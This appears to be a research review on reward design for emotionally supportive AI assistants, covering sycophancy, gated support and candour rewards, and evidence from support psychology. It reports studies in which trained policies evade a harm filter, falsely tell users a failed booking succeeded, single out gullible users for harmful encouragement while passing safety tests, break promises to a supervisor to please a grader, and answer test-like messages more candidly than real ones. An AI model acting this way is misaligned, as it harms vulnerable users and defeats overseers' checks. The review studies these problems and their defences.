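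*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which surface features, particularly apologetic language, changed language-model judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. An opening like "I'll be honest with you" might raise a reply's candour score in the same way, even if the reply then agrees with everything the user said.

A gradual penalty avoids the sudden jump at a threshold but has a similar limit. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* proposes a penalty on emotional similarity that applies only above 0.3, at a rate of 0.1. A similarity of 0.8 would therefore incur a penalty of 0.05, and anything up to 0.3 would incur none. The penalty is too small to change which reply wins if a flattering reply leads by 0.2 on support, as reply A (comfort and agreement) leads reply B (comfort and honesty) in the wedding example.

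Williams and colleagues observed a policy get past a filter during training. The filter, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it classified as harmful before the policy could learn from them. In simulated therapy and political conversations, the policy still learned to produce harmful replies consistently, although it had trained only on borderline cases that the filter had not flagged. In another setting, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded when trained without the filter, and learned to talk users out of booking instead when the filter was added.

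### Learning which users reward agreement

The same study tested whether harmful behaviour would spread to everyone if only a few users rewarded it. In the therapy conversations, users described urges towards violence or substance abuse, for example. The researchers made a small group "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the urge. These users' background descriptions implied they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while other users' descriptions implied independence.

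When only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to identify them and encourage their urges, while giving the other users appropriate advice. It also learned this targeting when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, since they rarely include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

Adding general safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. Filtering helped more, but no version of it worked best in every setting.

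Those experiments used models from 2024. In later work, Zhang and colleagues found targeting when the policy had access to each user's goal. Without that access, the policy endorsed all users more readily. They also tested empathy-trained models released by other developers and found none in which endorsement rose only for people who sought validation. Where endorsement rose, the increase for at-fault posters who asked for honesty was between 0.44 and 1.7 times the increase for those who asked for validation. One model, Kardia-R1, endorsed 64% of at-fault posters who asked for honesty, compared with 30% for the model it was trained from.

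A gate makes targeting more likely than it was in those released models, because the gate works as intended only if the policy can tell from the conversation which reward applies. The policy can use the same information to comfort people who are venting and to find people it will be rewarded for agreeing with. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, no fix at the training stage is yet established, and even carefully filtered training data can produce sycophancy.

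### When the policy can guess the grader

A policy might also learn a more general strategy than agreeing with the users who reward agreement, which is to work out what the grader rewards and provide it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves just like one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

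The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what users prefer. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another, while the other copy's documents swapped the two styles. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style showed how strongly the model followed the grader.

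They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions followed the grader more, but their choices between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed little. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), includes a test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then needs it to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

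These results come from coding tasks, and the paper warns that reward-seeking can depend on the setting. In a LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), one of the researchers said the method could also measure sycophancy but that they had not explored this. Anthropic provides evidence closer to conversation. It deliberately trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, and generalisation tests indicated that the model had adopted this as a goal.

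If the same thing happened with a gate, the policy would comfort users when it inferred that the support model was scoring and be candid when it inferred the candour model was. In most conversations that would look like the intended behaviour. It would fail where the grader's standard differs from the user's interests, for instance when the support model rewards agreement as if it were comfort. It could also mislead the developer, because a message that looks like a candour test would get a candid reply, while a similar message from a real user might not. Rewarding both qualities in every reply would remove the need to infer which grader is active, although the policy could still exploit flaws in the combined score.

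### Defences and the evidence for them

A simple precaution is to compute the gate only from text the policy did not write. Otherwise the assistant could influence a classifier that reads the whole conversation by writing "It sounds as though you just need to vent." With this precaution, the policy cannot affect the gate for a single reply. In longer conversations the defence is only partial, because the user's next message depends on what the assistant said. The simulated users who tried smoking show how a policy can exploit that influence.

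Fixing the label before the conversation starts prevents steering, since nothing the policy writes can change which reward applies. But as RLVER's fixed hidden intentions showed, it does not prevent a threshold shift if the policy can't see what determines the label. The label also stays the same when someone who began by venting later asks "Was I wrong?" One compromise is to take people's conversations with an earlier model, label each turn from the user's messages so far, and train the policy only on the next reply. The label can then change during the conversation without the current policy influencing it. The drawback is that training doesn't account for how a reply affects the rest of the conversation.

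A candour floor that applies whichever reward is active reduces what anyone can gain by gaming the gate. If the floor rules out reply A, feigned distress can get the user a gentler reply but not a false verdict. The evidence for this is indirect. The filters that Williams and colleagues used worked somewhat like a floor, and reduced harm in some settings but pushed the policy towards subtler behaviour in others. A low floor would also accept many evasive replies, so the developer would need a separate rule that a direct question gets an answer. The policy must also sometimes write replies that meet the floor, or training has nothing to reinforce, and in Zhang and colleagues' training runs the policy rarely challenged the user.

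Independent checks can make the floor harder to exploit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses automatic checkers that accept some bad answers along with the good ones. Feedback from the checker alone cannot reduce the bad answers without also losing good ones, because both receive the same reward. The paper uses audits of particular accepted answers to identify bad ones and make them less likely, changing the policy only in directions that do not reduce its overall chance of acceptance. This works if the correction is strong enough to outweigh training's tendency to reinforce errors. For a candour floor, people could audit a sample of the replies that only just passed.

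*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) provides more direct experimental evidence. Its method trains one model to find replies that a fixed reward model overrates and a second to recognise those replies from the reward model's internal activations. The second model then gates the reward during training. The method reduced exploitation in tests of sycophancy, bias towards long replies and gaming of coding tasks, while preserving or improving performance. It would still need testing on an emotional-support reward, where the second model must distinguish comfort from agreement.

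The best-supported way to detect the problem is to test pairs of messages that state the same facts with different emotional framing. Huang and colleagues, Shin and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all found differences this way. A developer can run the pairs through the gate alone to see how often distress changes its label, then through the assistant before and after training to see how often distress changes its verdict.

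The test need not be large. Suppose distress moves the verdict towards the user in 8% of pairs and away from the user in 3%. The net effect is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points for 500 pairs and 3.3 for 100, so 500 pairs would show it clearly and 100 might not. The developer also has to inspect the replies. In Shin and colleagues' first round of data, cut-off and empty replies made two leading models look resistant to emotional framing, and the effect appeared only after the researchers collected those conversations again. If the policy has learned to predict which reward model will grade it, the pairs should also read like ordinary users' messages, because the policy could be more candid in a test it recognises than with real users.

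## Whether people who are venting are better served without candour

Even a gate that classified every user correctly would be worth having only if people who vent are better off without an honest assessment. For the person who shouted at a sister's wedding, withholding one could mean either of two replies. Reply A comforts the writer and agrees that the family is being unfair. Reply D comforts the writer and asks how they are coping, without mentioning who was at fault. Switching is justified only if at least one of these serves the writer better than reply B, which offers comfort and also says that the shouting did harm. Hardly any research compares such replies directly, so much of the evidence comes from studies of how people support each other.

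### Matching support to the need

The theoretical argument for withholding an assessment is that support works best when it fits the need, an idea the psychologist Carolyn Cutrona proposed as the optimal matching model. In the version she developed with colleagues, support can be emotional, informational or practical, or it can raise someone's self-esteem or connect them with other people. The best type depends on how unpleasant the stressful event is, how long its consequences last, which part of life it affects, and whether the person can control it. A bereaved person mainly needs comfort, while someone with a problem they can still fix needs information.

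This supports switching less than it might seem to, because the model matches the reply to the event, whereas a gate matches it to what the user wants. The writer can't undo the shouting but can still apologise, so information is at least partly the right response under the model, even if the writer only wants comfort. Some later researchers have argued for matching support to the person instead, which is closer to what a gate would do.

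The evidence for matching is mixed. In *Matching of received social support with need for support*, Merluzzi, Philip and colleagues studied 171 cancer patients and 118 survivors, and their results fitted the model. But they measured everything at one time, so people who were coping well may have found it easier to get the right support. In filmed conversations between married couples, partners who answered a disclosure of feelings with emotional support tended to seem more sensitive, but matching made no such difference after a request for information. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, Batenburg and Das (2014) cite several studies that found the predicted benefits of matching and several that did not.

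The amount of support matters as well as the type. *Too much of a good thing* (2009) followed 103 newlywed couples for five years and compared the support each spouse received with what they wanted. Marital satisfaction fell as the gap grew in either direction, but too much support was the greater risk overall, and too much emotional support was at least as harmful as too little. Diary studies in *Disappointment's sting is greater than help's balm* (2013) linked too little emotional or practical support to worse moods and relationships, partly because people felt their partner was unresponsive. A support reward that always favours more comfort could therefore fail to meet people's needs, even when they want some comfort.

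### Advice nobody asked for

Research on unsolicited advice is closer to the case where a user vents and the assistant answers with a verdict. *Advise with Permission?* compared advice that people had agreed to hear, advice that was volunteered, and advice given after they had declined it. People rated advice they had declined worst and were least willing to act on it. In the first of two studies, they were as willing to use volunteered advice as permitted advice, except on a highly personal task, where permission made them more willing. The difference between volunteered and permitted advice was larger in the second study, which did not use students.

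People can also want advice without asking for it. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* examined both wanting advice and asking for it, and found that advice had better results when recipients wanted it. People who received unsolicited advice found it less useful and were less likely to follow it.

Some people welcome help they didn't request. In an exploratory analysis in *Social Support in Two Cultures*, unrequested help with a problem was the least stressful kind of support for European Americans, who felt more competent when they received it. The interviews in *Intrusive social support among Black and White individuals with type 2 diabetes* suggest that the type of help matters. People generally liked unrequested encouragement but disagreed about unrequested information and practical help.

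Comfort is therefore the safer opening when an assistant doesn't know what someone wants. These studies provide less guidance about honest assessments, which differ from advice. An assessment such as "The shouting did harm" recommends nothing and may be harder to hear than a suggestion. Cancer patients in one study that Batenburg and Das cite counted criticism among the unhelpful responses they had received. Still, most of this research measured how people received a remark, which is a poor test of whether it would have helped them.

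### Users who value validation from chatbots

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Some users dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation wrote that ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognise abuse, criticise themselves less or get through a crisis, and some credited it with saving their lives. By a rough count based on emotional words, about 10.0% of the discussion was positive about sycophantic behaviour and 9.5% was negative.

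Much of what these users praised was acknowledgement. A mental-health practitioner admired replies that told people it took courage to seek help, which an assistant can say without accepting their account of a quarrel. Another user cited the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's idea of "unconditional positive regard", which means accepting the client as a person without necessarily approving of everything they do. People who recognised that they had been abused may have needed endorsement too, because they had to hear that the abuse wasn't their fault. A good candour reward would also favour that reply, because it is true.

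Some users on the forum also reported harm. One with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request and left them stuck in a spiral. Another worried that constant validation encouraged people to distance themselves from friends who were trying to help. Noshin and colleagues recommend adapting validation to the context instead of eliminating it. But people who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are not typical users, and someone comforted by a chatbot can't know how they would have fared with a franker one.

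Participants in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) also valued validation, even when the chatbot told them nothing new. One was relieved to learn that they hadn't missed anything. That reassurance is a favourable assessment, and it is only worth having if it is honest. Another, who received "lots of validation", thought it might have been better if the chatbot had challenged them.

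### Comfort compared with a new perspective

Batenburg and Das measured both how people felt after a reply and how much they liked it. They had 115 people, mostly students, write for 15 minutes about a very stressful event. About half explored their deepest feelings, which resembles venting, while the others wrote about the event's consequences, challenges and any positive aspects. Participants then received one of two messages, supposedly from another participant, or no message. The comforting message said that the experience must have been intense and that the sender understood how it felt. The other encouraged reappraisal, or seeing the event in a different light, by expressing admiration for how the writer had dealt with the situation and mentioning learning from it.

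The table shows the results for people who had written about their feelings. Both scales run from 1 to 5, and lower is better.

| Message received | Negative emotions | Symptoms such as headache |
|---|---|---|
| Reappraising | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Comforting | 2.35 | 1.86 |
| None | 2.19 | 1.69 |

Batenburg and Das had expected comfort to work best for this group, but it did no better than silence. Participants still rated the two messages about equally appropriate, pleasant and supportive, and their ratings had almost no correlation with how they felt (0.09).

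The experiment is only weak evidence for candour, because the reappraising message contained no criticism. It praised everyone for handling their situation well, whatever they had written, so the person who shouted at the wedding would have received undeserved praise. The experiment does suggest that someone in distress can benefit from a new perspective straight away. The sample was small, with about 18 people in each row of the table. The evidence that the messages' effect on emotions depended on the writing task fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers adjusted for the seriousness of the topic.

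### Co-rumination and anger

Repeated venting may carry a risk that a single exchange does not. *Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys* (2002), by the psychologist Amanda Rose, describes friends who repeatedly discuss the same problems, speculate about them and dwell on bad feelings. Young people who did this more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Such talk may not cause the symptoms, since unhappy people have more to discuss, but the study does show that a conversation can bring two people closer without making either feel better. An assistant trained only to comfort could continue such conversations indefinitely, whereas a friend would eventually tire of them.

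Kjærvik and Bushman's (2024) meta-analysis of 154 anger-management studies found that activities that calm the body, such as meditation and slow breathing, reduced anger, while activities that excite it, such as jogging or hitting a bag, did not reduce it on average. This is good evidence against the idea that people need to let anger out physically. It is much weaker evidence about telling someone what happened, although people often take the evidence on anger to show that venting doesn't work. Research on expressive writing, in which people write about their deepest feelings, suggests that disclosure can improve health over time. Batenburg and Das cite an experiment by Lu and Stanton in which writing about both feelings and reappraisal worked better overall than writing about either alone.

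### What endorsement does to a conflict

Experiments on false comfort by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a reply to someone who is venting can also affect the people they are venting about. The version of the study published in *Science* added a second experiment with imagined conflicts, in which some participants believed a person had written the reply. The table shows how endorsement, compared with criticism, changed participants' answers on seven-point scales.

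| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply warm or neutral in style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person, about 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the endorsing AI. They often called that AI "objective" or "fair".

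A warm, human style had no significant effect on participants' belief that they were right or on their willingness to repair the relationship. The harm came from endorsement, so an assistant should be able to sound kind without causing harm. Participants trusted a reply labelled as AI less than one they thought a person had written, but endorsement influenced them about as much in both cases.

These results are strong evidence against reply A but much weaker evidence against D. The experiments compared endorsement with criticism, so criticism may have caused part of the difference by making people more willing to apologise. They included no neutral reply for comparison, and the researchers report that people often read neutral replies as agreement. Someone who describes shouting at a wedding and gets only sympathy might conclude that the assistant sees nothing wrong with it. The assistant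 could add that it knows only part of the story, but no one has tested whether that would prevent the misunderstanding.

The participants were also Americans whom the researchers had asked to discuss a conflict, which is different from choosing to vent. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the researchers sought ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts for the live chat to limit distress. The effects might be larger or smaller for someone who is very upset.

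### Supportive replies that strengthen a distorted belief

Agreement can also harm people who are too hard on themselves. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose repeated exhaustion makes them feel useless. The assistant gently suggests that the user might just be "limited" and would do better to avoid situations that keep showing it. The reply is kind in tone but confirms the belief that is hurting the user.

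To test whether automatic evaluators notice this, the researchers created three replies for each of 500 users. One subtly reinforced a distorted belief, one acknowledged the distress without challenging or reinforcing the belief, and one combined empathy with encouragement to question it. The three kinds of reply had the same average length and sounded similarly supportive.

A language-model judge with written criteria scored 0.35 at separating the harmful replies from the other two kinds. The measure, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless categories. A judge that called every reply harmless would have scored 0.40. The researchers' method, which estimates how a reply changes the user's emotions and distorted thinking, scored 0.65. A language-model judge scored 0.74 on a small test with a different format, so the low score of 0.35 may depend on how the researchers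 set up the task.

Han and colleagues measured detection and did not study how the replies affected users. In training, though, a support reward model as insensitive as that judge could give the harmful replies high scores. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes analyses of real chat logs from people who had delusional episodes, in which chatbots built on their own earlier messages and so kept distorted ideas going after the user's original contribution. These severe cases don't show how often this happens in ordinary venting.

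An honest assessment would comfort the exhausted user, because exhaustion doesn't make anyone useless. *CompanionBench* (2026), which tests companion chatbots, has a criterion for such conversations, except during a crisis. Replies score lowest if they agree with the user's attack on themselves or correct it in cold, clinical terms, and highest if they validate the feeling first and then tentatively suggest another view. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, similarly instructs its graders that a reply can resist a distorted belief and still be warm. Both reflect researchers' views of a good reply, and neither shows that users fare better after one. But they do show that a gate shouldn't treat candour as something distressed people need protection from.

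### Postponing an assessment

An assistant could also comfort the user now and give an assessment later. Reply D allows this because the assistant can say in its next message that the shouting did harm. After reply A, it would have to contradict itself to say so.

Batenburg and Das describe two theories that recommend roughly this order. Jacobsen argued in 1986 that people need emotional support in a crisis and help with thinking during the period of change afterwards. Rimé distinguished an early need for comfort from a later need to make sense of the event. In Batenburg and Das's own experiment, reappraisal helped people who had just poured out their feelings, which seems to contradict both theories. But nearly two thirds of the participants wrote about an event from about a year ago or earlier, so the experiment doesn't show what to say to someone on the night of the wedding. The turn-by-turn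 guides in CARE also moved from comfort towards insight, but they were learned from replies that people preferred, without any measure of how those people fared later.

A gate that scores one reply at a time can reward this order only if its label changes during the conversation. It could apply the support reward to the first reply and the candour reward once the user asks, "Was I wrong?" However, D earns the same reward whether or not an assessment follows. If the user never asks and the gate keeps choosing the support reward, the model never gives the assessment it postponed.

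A developer could instead score whole conversations, rewarding comfort in the early replies and an honest assessment by the end. Many users would leave before the end, though. Suppose a fraction a of users would take in an immediate assessment, a fraction b would take it in after some comfort, and a fraction r would stay long enough to receive it. Postponing reaches more people only if

r × b > a

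With invented values of 0.4 for a and 0.7 for b, at least 58% of users would have to stay. Nobody seems to have measured these fractions for conversations with an assistant.

Training on whole conversations is also harder. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the difficulty as one of credit assignment, because training can't easily link a reply to a result that comes long afterwards and tends to follow immediate signals instead. And some assessments can't wait. If the writer is about to send the sister a furious message, they need to hear tonight that it will make things worse.

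The delay can be as short as a sentence. Reply B acknowledges the hurt before it mentions the harm, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time can favour that order, as the criterion in CompanionBench does. Putting both in one reply removes the risk that the user leaves before reading the assessment, but it also gives an assessment to people who only wanted someone to listen.

### What people prefer and what helps them later

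Immediate reactions are a poor guide to any of these choices. Participants in the *Science* study preferred the replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship, and the students in the writing experiment liked two messages equally although only one made them feel better. In research by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Anderson and colleagues, people readily took personal advice from AI assistants but were no better off for it. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode trained on delayed results, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards a goal. Users could choose in advance whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them, which would let them agree to criticism they might not want in the moment.

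Measuring only the immediate effect can also make venting look worse than it is. Batenburg and Das mention evidence that expressing emotions increases distress at first but improves well-being later. The *Science* study did not follow anyone beyond a single interaction, so it does not show that candour helps in the longer run.

No long-term trial appears to have compared comfort alone with comfort plus an honest assessment for people who vent to an AI assistant. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive replies like B, replies like D, or D followed by an assessment in a later message, then ask about their distress and relationships after several weeks. They should also question the other person in the conflict, because the writer might feel better after a month of sympathy while the sister is still waiting for an apology.
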